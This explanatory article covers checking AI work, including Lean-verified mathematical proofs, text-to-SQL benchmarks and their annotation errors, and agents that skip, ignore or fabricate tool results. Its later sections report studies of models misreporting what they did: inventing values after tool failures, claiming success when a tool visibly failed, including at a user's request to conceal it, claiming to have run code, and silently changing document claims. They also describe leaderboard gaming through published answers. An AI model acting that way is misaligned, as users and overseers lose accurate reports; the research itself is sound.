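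A mistake that makes the statement too strong is less dangerous. If the model had written that the formula fails for every n, no proof would pass, because n = 0 gives 41 and the statement would be false. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* gives a research example from the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The release also covers related functions, and two of its statements need a strict inequality to exclude zeros that lie on the edge of the region. Without the inequality those statements would be false, so nobody could have proved them by mistake. Reviewers should look hardest for translations that make a theorem easier to prove.

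Mismatches between papers and their Lean code are common enough to matter. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, explains how to test such code and says nobody had yet tested this release systematically. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mathstodon, the post reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

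OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and some of the formalizations seem to have been unfinished, so the 13% is not an error rate for automatic translation. It also counts only cases where the main theorem is missing altogether, and a dropped condition such as n > N would be harder to spot. In the t·c·r formula, a proof checker brings c close to 1, and most of the remaining risk is in t, the chance of a correct translation.

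The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how to manage that risk. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- The statement comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it.
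- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers, including `con-leche`, accepted the exported proof.

People had to understand only the short statement and the definitions behind it, while programs dealt with the 17 million lines.

### Whether strong models need a checker

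Judging by results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, strong models seem able to do without a checker. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems by writing proofs in Lean. People had to translate the problems for it first, and the hardest took it days. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, which was enough for gold. Coda Story reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote got a perfect score in July 2026.

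These results aren't a controlled comparison. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the Olympiad's president as saying that the organization "cannot validate the methods" behind the 2025 results, including the computing power used and any human involvement. The article also notes that AlphaProof's methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Still, the trend is clear, and a model no longer needs Lean to find a proof for a contest problem.

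But people graded those proofs. An Olympiad solution is usually a few pages long, and the graders already know how to solve the problem. The results show that a model can find a proof without a proof checker, but not that a reader can rely on an unchecked proof.

Research proofs are often far harder to grade. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A human author's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release or soon after, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Three AI-written papers in OpenAI's October release, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted over a sign error, the kind of mistake that a kernel catches.

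Some mathematicians already wait for Lean to verify a result before announcing it. According to Computational Complexity, Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the equations of fluid flow, made three results public in September 2026 but held back another because its Lean verification hadn't finished. The case for using a proof checker gets stronger as models write longer proofs.

### The research proofs of 2026

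Several of the year's major results came with Lean code:

| Result | Released by | Account in ordinary language | Lean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Anthropic | A 1995 exposition of the known proof | Complete proof |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force, September | OpenAI | Paper and write-up | Public repository |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Levent Alpöge, using Claude | None at release | 17 million lines |
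| VP ≠ VNP, November | Anthropic | 70-page paper | About 73,000 lines |
| VP ≠ VNP, November | OpenAI | Paper | About 440,000 lines |

Unlike the rest, Fermat's Last Theorem already had a known proof. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model formalized the whole argument. Buzzard had been working on the same task by a more modern route.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's model proved that their solutions can develop a singularity, a point where the flow breaks down, in finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to The Next Web. The outlet's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes the published result as narrower than the announcement suggested. Hales lists it as "forced blowup", meaning an outside force acts on the fluid. A summary that drops the word "forced" would describe a different theorem, even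 if Lean had checked the original.

VP ≠ VNP is about the cost of computing with additions and multiplications. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, explains it with a 3 × 3 matrix containing the numbers 1 to 9. There are six ways to pick one number from each row and each column and multiply the three together. The determinant adds three of these products and subtracts the other three:

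45 + 84 + 96 − 48 − 72 − 105 = 0

Adding all six gives the permanent, 450. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large matrix, but the theorem implies that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Whether P equals NP remains open.

Anthropic's Lean version of its VP ≠ VNP proof fills 324 files, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with about six times as much Lean code, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026). *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. Someone who wants to know why the theorem is true can therefore compare the two arguments, which the Lean certificates alone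 wouldn't help them do.

### What certification leaves to the commentator

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medalists criticized AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their statement, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A new proof normally leads to talks, discussions and simplifications, and eventually to a textbook account that students can follow. The medalists argue that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

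Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of understanding and proof have changed before. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and groups of mathematicians may have to interpret AI proofs in the same way. Nguyen and the medalists disagree about how much harm the companies are doing, but on either view somebody still has to explain the proofs.

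In 2016 Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem in quantum information, and OpenAI has now proved the stronger one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the new proof is correct, partly because it reportedly has a Lean version, and can see that it starts where the 2016 paper stopped. But Yuen finds OpenAI's account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque" and says the proof will take time to digest.

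A language model can help with that work, but the certificate doesn't cover the model's explanations. For example, Lean can certify that n² + n + 41 is composite for infinitely many positive integers n. A model can then explain that when n is a positive multiple of 41, every term is divisible by 41. If it adds that these are the only such n, the claim will sound like part of the same explanation, but it is false because n = 44 gives 2,021, which is 43 × 47.

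## Answering questions from a database

Like Lean, a database can give a correct result that doesn't answer the question. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a manager asks, "How many orders are overdue?" The company's database holds this table, named `orders`:

| id | due_date | status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026-11-12 | delivered |
| 2 | 2026-11-18 | open |
| 3 | 2026-11-21 | cancelled |
| 4 | 2026-11-27 | open |
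| 5 | 2026-11-29 | delivered |
| 6 | 2026-12-09 | open |

A language model might translate the question into SQL, the standard language for database queries, like this:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE due_date < '2026-12-01';
```

The database counts five rows, and the model writes "Five orders are overdue." But two of those orders have already arrived, and a customer cancelled a third. The manager almost certainly means orders that somebody still has to deliver, which takes one more condition:

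```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE due_date < '2026-12-01'
  AND status NOT IN ('delivered', 'cancelled');
```

This query returns 2. Both queries run without an error, so a manager who sees only the final sentence can't tell which one the model used. An analyst at the company would know that finished and cancelled orders don't count as overdue, but the table doesn't contain that rule.

### How text-to-SQL systems work

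Text-to-SQL systems translate questions in ordinary language into SQL. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, survey more than 100 papers and technical resources on them. The designs vary, but a typical system goes through these steps:

1. It picks the tables and columns that the question refers to. A company's database can have more than a thousand columns, and their names can be ambiguous. In a film database, "name" could be an actor's or a director's.
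2. It matches words in the question to stored values. If the query above spelled the status `'canceled'`, with one "l", it would no longer exclude order 3 and would return 3.
3. The model writes the query. Some systems have it write several and then select one.
4. The database runs the query.
5. If the database returns an error message, the model reads it and writes a corrected query.

Newer systems often let the model explore the database before it writes the final query. It might list every status in the `orders` table, which would reveal the spelling "cancelled". The list would also show that some orders are finished, and a strong model may then work out that they aren't overdue.

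### Why running a query doesn't show that it is right

If the model writes `duedate` instead of `due_date`, the database rejects the query with a message such as "no such column: duedate", and the model can easily fix the name. But the database checks only that the query is well formed and that the names in it exist. It has no definition of "overdue", so it can't check whether the query uses the right one. As a check on whether a query answers the question, the database is complete but unsound, because it runs correct queries but also many wrong ones.

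In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 40 questions about US vehicle-safety complaints, showing it only the layout of the tables. The database ran 97% of the model's queries, but only 65% of the results were right. Repairs based on error messages could have helped only with the 3% of queries that failed to run.

Having another model review the query catches only some errors. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 2,018 expert-labeled examples, on which the best models detected semantic errors with about 75% accuracy. Generating several queries and taking the most common result doesn't help if they all use the same wrong definition.

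### Scores on BIRD and Spider 2.0

BIRD is the most widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. It has 12,751 questions about 95 databases in 37 professional fields, and the data is in its original, often messy form. Each question comes with a reference query written by a person, and most systems also receive a hint with background knowledge. For example, one hint explains that a certain loan requires the account type to be "OWNER". BIRD counts a system's query as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query, a measure called execution accuracy.

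*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* reports that data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. The strongest published result that Dave and colleagues found is 81.67%, by Agentar-Scale-SQL. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gives Google's figures of 80.04% for Gemini-SQL2, which Google built for this task, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The last two are general models, and both now have successors.

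XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* describes 632 problems that are closer to the work of a large company. They come from real business databases, which often have more than 1,000 columns and need queries of more than 100 lines. The Snow version contains 547 tasks on the cloud database Snowflake. An agent using o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 23.6% on this version. By 2026 the top system, Native mini, had reached 90.3%.

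The best score is higher on Spider 2.0 than on BIRD, which is odd because Spider 2.0 has larger databases and longer queries. One likely reason is that XLANG Lab has published the expected result for every Spider 2.0 task, whereas BIRD keeps its test set hidden. A team can therefore adjust its system until its results match the published ones. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of this has happened, so a company shouldn't expect 90% on its own database.

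Newer benchmarks try to avoid these problems. LiveSQLBench keeps adding tasks, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training, according to *HarnessSQL* (2026). BIRD-Interact gives the model a simulated user to question when a request is unclear. This is closer to the manager's question, where a careful assistant might ask whether delivered orders count. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17.00% in the other. GPT-5 is an older model, so current ones may do much better.

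*Tursio Database Search* (2026) points out that execution accuracy also does not assess the sentence the user reads. A system would get full marks for returning 2 even if it then told the manager that two customers were waiting.

### Errors in the benchmarks' own answers

*SALUS* (2026) notes that these leaderboards assume the reference answers are correct. Many aren't. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an AI agent test each reference query against its database and report anything suspicious. People with SQL expertise then reviewed every reported problem and looked for similar ones. They found errors in 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a public subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks whose reference queries were public. Their examples include:

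- a question about enrollment in grades 1 to 12, where the reference query also counts kindergarten;
- a question about the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, where the query sorts the times as text, so that a lap of 11 minutes would rank as faster than one of 2 minutes;
- a request for the weather near a given point, where the query swaps latitude and longitude;
- four tasks in which a date range ends at the first moment of its last day, so the query misses almost all of that day.

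All these queries run, so people who know SQL well make the same kind of silent error as the models. More than half of the faulty examples in each benchmark involved misunderstanding the data or the table layout.

Seven Spider 2.0 tasks accept an answer only if the system removes the quotation marks from it, although the questions don't mention this. A system could hardly pass all seven without learning the rule from the published results. The audit used the answers from August 2025, and XLANG Lab has since revised some of them.

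The error rates of 52.8% for BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% for Spider 2.0-Snow include ambiguous questions, so the share of reference queries that are wrong is lower. In a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's development set, Jin and Zhu corrected 48 and changed the query in 41. Other audits found somewhat lower rates. The company Arcwise had reported 161 errors in the same 498 Mini-Dev questions, or 32%, and *GBV-SQL* (2025) found errors in over 30% of another BIRD sample. An error rate of one third is still high enough to make small differences between systems' scores meaningless.

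Jin and Zhu then ran 16 systems on the 100 questions before and after correcting them. On average, 16.4 answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so the average score rose by about eight points. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first, while Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh. In five of the cases where CHESS gained, the reference query had counted duplicates that CHESS correctly left out.

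The rankings before and after correction correlated at only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. The original rankings on these 100 questions correlated at 0.85 with those on the full development set, so an unusual sample doesn't explain the low correlation. Still, 100 questions are too few to establish a new ranking.

Execution accuracy can also overstate how often queries are correct, because a wrong query may return the right result by luck. If the `orders` table held only orders 2, 4 and 6, both overdue queries would return 2, and both would be marked correct. *SynSQL* (2026) tested for this by requiring queries to return the right result on a second, generated database as well. This lowered BIRD scores by a relative 6–9%, which would reduce a score of 80% to about 74%.

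Some questions also have more than one right answer. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Spider 2.0 found this to be true of many of their tasks as more teams submitted results. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends checking each query against several acceptable references.

An 80% score on BIRD therefore doesn't mean that one answer in five is wrong. Scores on corrected questions are more reliable. On expert-corrected BIRD questions, the best system in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) had an accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the human score of 92.96%. The human score comes from the original benchmark, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests that models can translate questions into SQL about as well as people when the questions and hints are clear, although nobody in a company writes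 a hint for each question.

### Defining each quantity once

Rumiantsau and Fokeev report that in BIRD's original tests, the hints raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.88% to 54.89% and human experts' accuracy from 72.37% to 92.96%. Without the hints, the experts were missing the same background knowledge that the model was.

A company can't write hints for questions it hasn't received, but it can define each business quantity once and use the definition for every question. A collection of such definitions is a semantic layer. The entry for overdue orders might look like this:

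```
overdue_orders:
  count: orders.id
  where: due_date < today
         AND status NOT IN ('delivered', 'cancelled')
```

Rumiantsau and Fokeev distinguish two forms of semantic layer. In the context form, the definitions go into the model's prompt and the model still writes the SQL, so it can omit the condition on status. In the runtime form, the model selects only `overdue_orders` and any grouping, such as "by month", and software builds the query. Every question that uses this definition then gets the same count.

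The model can still select the wrong definition. For example, it might choose `late_deliveries`, which counts orders that arrived after their due date. But a manager can spot this mistake more easily than a missing line of SQL if the answer names the definition.

Several groups have compared accuracy with and without definitions. Two of them sell semantic layers.

| Who ran the test | Sells semantic layers | Model | Without definitions (%) | With definitions (%) |
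|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD's creators | No | GPT-4 | 34.9 | 54.9 |
| Researchers using Bayer's drug-safety data | No | GPT-4 | 8.3 | 78.3 |
| An architect at Cox Automotive | No | Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 68 in the prompt, 100 with the full system |
| Cube | Yes | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 45.5–50.5 | 67.7–68.7 |
| dbt Labs | Yes | GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.1 | 100 |

The Bayer and dbt Labs figures are as reported by Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube. In their own test, three models answered 100 questions about a retail dataset. Adding a 4 KB document of definitions raised each model's score by 17 to 23 points, but all three still got almost a third of the questions wrong.

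Accuracy rose in every test, including those run by testers who weren't selling a product, so the benefit is probably real. Its size depends mainly on how many questions rely on rules the database doesn't contain. The GPT-4 results are old, and BIRD's hints are tailored to each question, so they help more than a general list of definitions would.

Pillai, the Cox Automotive architect, was testing his own framework. It puts the definitions in the prompt, then has software check each query against them and send back any that break a rule. Most of the improvement from 68% to 100% seems to come from telling the model the rules rather than from the checks. Many questions depended on which manufacturer's records the user was allowed to see, and only the full system was told this rule. In a companion test on invented data, the checks sent back queries for only 9 of 82 questions.

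The checks give some assurance that doesn't depend on the model. With four models, including the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B, no query in the full system left out a required filter or went beyond the user's permissions. This was to be expected, because the queries were scored with the same kind of check. Llama still answered only 74.5% of the ordinary questions correctly, and the prompts were about four times as long as without the framework.

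The checks don't cover quantities missing from the semantic layer. In a harder set of questions, Pillai asked for a "year-over-year change", which the layer didn't define, and Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula in all three runs. A runtime layer would have returned an error, because the model can request only quantities the layer defines. dbt Labs reports that failures with its layer were typically refusals, while failures with text-to-SQL were wrong numbers presented as correct.

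The dbt Labs comparison is the only one in the table in which software wrote the SQL, so the measured evidence for the runtime form comes from a company that sells it. The argument for it is still sound, because software that always applies the same definition can't leave out the condition on status. A company could reasonably start with the quantities that people act on most often. For other questions, the model can write its own SQL, as long as the answer includes the query and is labeled as less certain.

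### Fetching public statistics from Data Commons

Data Commons is Google's collection of public statistics from sources such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. In 2024 it had more than 250 billion data points and millions of variables, too many for a model to learn by name. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to request figures in ordinary language. Software identifies the statistic, place and kind of question (such as a ranking or comparison) in each request, then fills in one of a small set of query templates.

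Researchers tested two methods on 101 questions. In one, Retrieval Interleaved Generation, the model writes its answer and adds a request to the Data Commons database next to each figure. The system then shows the retrieved figure beside the model's own. For example, one answer to a question about whether the use of renewables has increased gave their share of global energy consumption as 18.71%, up from 16.87% in 2000, and named the source in a note.

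For the larger of two models, Data Commons returned 114 figures to compare with the model's own. The retrieved figure was right in 58.8% of cases and the model's in 16.7%. The training had made the model more inclined to give statistics, so the untrained model might have made fewer errors of this kind. Both figures were wrong in 27.2% of cases, mostly because Data Commons returned a related statistic, often because it didn't have the one requested. As with the five overdue orders, the number was real but wasn't what the question asked for.

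The other method, Retrieval Augmented Generation, fetches the data before the model answers. A small model turns the user's question into several requests, and the resulting tables go into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The prompts averaged 38,000 tokens. About 99% of the figures in the answers matched the tables, so Gemini copied the figures faithfully, but this doesn't show whether the tables were the right ones.

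Gemini was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the figures. With the larger of the two request-writing models, 76.4% of its 123 inferences were correct, 19.5% were wrong and 4.1% had no support in the data. Its errors included leaving a country out of a top five and inferring from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families.

Both methods often found nothing. Data Commons answered only about a quarter of the requests in the first method, and 24–29% of the answers in the second used its figures. Google released the trained models as DataGemma. The researchers planned to expand the training data from about 600 examples to hundreds of thousands or more, and eventually to build the methods into Gemini. Better training should improve the requests, but it can't supply the datasets missing from Data Commons, which were one of the main reasons the methods found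 nothing.

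## How models skip, ignore or invent tool results

Even when a tool holds the right figure, the model may not pass it on to the reader. The model can answer without calling the tool, replace the result with its own figure, add details to the result, or give a value after the tool has failed. The answer can sound equally confident in all four cases. The system's log shows which one happened, because it records the question, the calls that software ran, the results and the answer.

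Suppose a manager asks how many orders were late in November, and the correct count is 212.

| Failure | What the log shows | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model skips the call | No call that software ran | "About 180 orders were late." |
| It ignores the result | A call and the result 212, but another figure in the answer | "180 orders were late." |
| It adds details | A call and the result 212, plus something found in neither the result nor the question | "212 orders were late, 40 of them in Denver." |
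| It gives a value after a failure | A call, followed by an error or an unusable result | "No orders were late." |

*ToolFailBench* measures the first three failures with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers. For example, a stock-price tool returns $247.83 where the training data suggests about $180, so an answer near $180 shows that the model didn't use the result. The other 250 tasks need no tool. A rule-based program and two language models label each log, and the majority label is used.

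The table shows the results for some of the 19 models on the tasks that need a tool.

| Model | Clean use (%) | Call skipped (%) | Result ignored (%) | Details added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.8 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
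| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| Average of all 19 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

Grok-4.3 had the best score, at 86.33%. Skipping was more common than ignoring in 18 of the 19 models, and on average four times as common. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, called a tool in 98% of the tasks that didn't need one, but often ignored the result in tasks that did.

### The tool is never called

ToolFailBench's "skipped" label includes answers from memory, refusals, calls to the wrong tool, and calls that the model typed into its answer as ordinary text, which no software ran. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, so a model that reasons at length may have run out before making its call. The 19.3% is therefore an upper estimate of how often models chose to rely on memory.

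The software around the model can also cause the failure. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) analyzed 33,583 logs from 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In 0% to 42.5% of logs, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's result when no call had run.

Gurram traces most of these cases to the harness, the software that runs an agent's tool calls. When a model wrote a call and a final answer in the same output, the harness gave priority to the answer and ended the episode without running the call. For example, a model might write a call for the weather in London and also give a final answer of 14°C. Stopping the model's output as soon as it writes a call would prevent this.

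Scores based on the answer alone can hide the problem. The benchmark's stored references only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Its original scoring method could pass an answer just because it contained a word such as "weather". On 306 logs from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rarely ran its tools, that method scored the model 63.4%. Gurram's validator, which checks the calls, their parameters and the reported values, scored it 5.6%.

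Three human annotators also judged 100 answers against the same descriptions, and in eight cases the majority approved a plausible result even though the agent had run no tool.

In 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it had not. OpenAI's own tests found that o3 tended to make more claims than the earlier o1, so it made more correct claims and more incorrect ones. OpenAI now lists o3 as no longer in production, so these findings are weak evidence about current models.

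A skipped call is the easiest of the four failures to catch and to prevent. Software can catch it just by checking whether a call ran. ToolFailBench let the model decide whether to call a tool, but a designer can prevent skipped calls by requiring the call or computing the facts first.

### The tool's result is ignored

ToolFailBench's prompts may partly explain its low rate of ignored results. The finance prompt calls the tool's output "ground truth" and instructs models never to replace it with a remembered value. Excluding the two Llama models, the median model still ignored the result in 12.2% of finance tasks, compared with 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks, by the rule-based program's stricter count. One possible reason is that models have strongly memorized share prices and company valuations.

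In mathematics, a model often writes Python partway through its reasoning and can then choose between its own answer and the code's. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained to work this way. The prompt for one of them, SimpleTIR, lets the model "choose to believe or not believe" the code's output.

One of their problems is to find a², where a is the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code returned 17, which is correct because the nearest points have x² = 16 and y = −1, and 16 + 1 = 17. But the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and gave that as its answer.

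Xu and colleagues had a language model review more than 32,000 solutions to see how common this is. In 40–60% of the wrong solutions, the reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. Ignoring correct results accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of four models and four datasets.

That figure is a share of errors, whereas ToolFailBench reports a share of tasks. If a model solves 60% of its problems, 15% of its errors is 6% of all problems, close to ToolFailBench's average of 4.8%. The figure may not hold for larger systems, because the models had at most 32 billion parameters. The labels also depend on the reviewing model.

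Telling a model always to believe the code would cause other errors, because the code may be a wrong translation of the problem. Xu and colleagues instead use the model's confidence in the code it wrote. If p₁ to pₙ are the highest probabilities that the model assigned to any token at each position in the code, the confidence is their geometric mean:

C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80, C is 0.92, so a single doubtful token lowers C noticeably. If C is at least 0.96, software inserts an instruction into the model's reasoning to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to reconsider the code or the reasoning.

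This raised average accuracy on five sets of problems by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. Accuracy fell when the researchers set the threshold so low that the model always trusted the code. The method needs token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. A model can also be confident in code that solves the wrong problem.

Models can override documents in the same way. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models summarizing a document often changed claims that conflicted with their beliefs, without disclosing the change.

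### Details are added to the result

Models rarely invented details in ToolFailBench, doing so in 0.9% of tasks on average and 2.4% for the worst model. But its tasks require a few sentences in a fixed format, and it counts only invented structured information, such as figures, dates and names. Unsupported claims were more common in the longer, freer reports in *Fact and Fluency*.

Software can find details the model added by comparing the values in the answer with those in the log. Gurram's validator extracts temperatures, prices, dates, names and similar values, and looks for each in the correct tool result or the question. It also accepts unit conversions and simple calculations, such as giving 12°C as the mean of 10°C and 14°C. When calculations aren't allowed, the validator rejects some legitimate answers, and the agents' measured accuracy falls from 46.8% to 45.0%.

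A similar comparison can run before the reader sees the answer and block any figure without a source. It would catch "40 of them in Denver", but not an invented explanation such as "because of a carrier's strike", which contains no value to look up.

### The tool fails and the model gives a value anyway

A tool can fail openly, by returning an error, or silently, by reporting success without a usable value. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They wrote 1,024 items covering 16 fictional company systems and eight kinds of failure. Each item asks for an exact value, such as an account balance, that the model can get only from its tool. The model must call the tool, and every call returns the same unusable result.

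For example, the tool may report the status "ok" and give the balance as `#Zx!!`. An honest answer says that the account service returned an unreadable value. The study counts two kinds of answer as dishonest:

- a fabrication, which gives a value without a warning, whether the model invents $4,182.30 or repeats `#Zx!!` as the balance;
- an unfaithful refusal, which withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as that the model can't access account balances.

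The main results cover the 688 items that ask for something the tool should provide. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them under a neutral prompt and under a deployment prompt, which told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The table shows the percentage of dishonest responses.

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Status "ok", value redacted | 30.2 | 45.3 |
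| Status "ok", value corrupted | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Status "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| Status "ok", needed field missing | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Status "ok", empty result | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Status "ok", response cut off before the value | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Server error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| All failures | 10.2 | 14.1 |

Under the deployment prompt, none of the 172 responses to an open failure was dishonest. The overall rate of 14.10% depends on the benchmark's mix of failures, in which eight types appear equally often and six are silent. A company whose tools report their errors properly should expect a lower rate.

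The 45.3% for redacted values is also hard to interpret, because the published rates don't distinguish between a model that invents a balance and one that writes "The balance is [REDACTED]", which would hardly mislead anyone. An out-of-date balance is more dangerous because it looks like a normal answer.

The results come mainly from one older model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family, assigned the labels, and one person checked a sample of 30. Three other models, including OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, also fabricated more often under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one.

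Sethi and colleagues suggest turning silent failures into explicit errors before the model sees them. They haven't tested this, but their results suggest it would work. Much of it takes only ordinary code, which can match a null value, a missing field or the text "[REDACTED]" exactly and replace the whole response with an error. Catching out-of-date values requires a rule about how old each kind of data may be. Empty results also need care, because a query for late orders may correctly find none.

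### A required status line

The researchers also audited the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents, and none told the model what to do when a tool fails. They therefore added an instruction to the deployment prompt that requires the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. The model must choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value. The instruction's examples include an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text.

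The status line cut dishonest responses from 97 to 6 of the 688 (14.10% to 0.87%). It corrected 92 responses and made one worse. Two instructions that only told the model to check the tool's output were less effective, with dishonesty rates of 4.51% and 6.54%.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to giving an answer. That is plausible, but the examples listed in the instruction closely match the failures in the test and may account for some of the gain. A test with unlisted failures would be harder.

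The instruction also helped, though less, when the researchers added it to the prompts of three existing frameworks. The rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents.

Software can read the status line as well. More than 99% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while nearly half of those without the line contained a fabrication. A system could therefore hold back any response without a status line and ask the model again.

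Every tool call in the study had failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. Before using the status line, a designer should test it on successful calls and count how often the model wrongly reports a failure. The line is the model's judgement of the result, so ordinary code should set the status wherever it can detect the failure.

### When the user presses for an answer

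Models can claim that a task succeeded even when a tool has visibly failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks with visible tool failures, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program. People labeled 3,600 responses. With an ordinary prompt, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses, for example by saying that a page had passed a check when the browser had timed out.

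This seems to contradict the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found for open failures. The results probably differ because of what the user asked for. In a fifth of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the user demanded a choice, such as yes or no, and in another fifth, the user asked the model to conceal the failure.

Among the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate of false success was 85.0% when the user forced a choice. It was near zero when the request was neutral or urgent, or when the user expected a particular answer. Their overall rate of 28.5% implies a rate of roughly 55% when the user asked for concealment. The tasks also differed between these groups, so the wording of the requests may not explain the whole difference.

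The researchers compared the ordinary prompt with two others. One told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed and to disclose the problem. The other required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Result across six models (%) | Ordinary prompt | Told to be transparent | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of success | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Invented details | 28.3 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
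| Useful responses | 74.9 | 89.2 | 98.8 |

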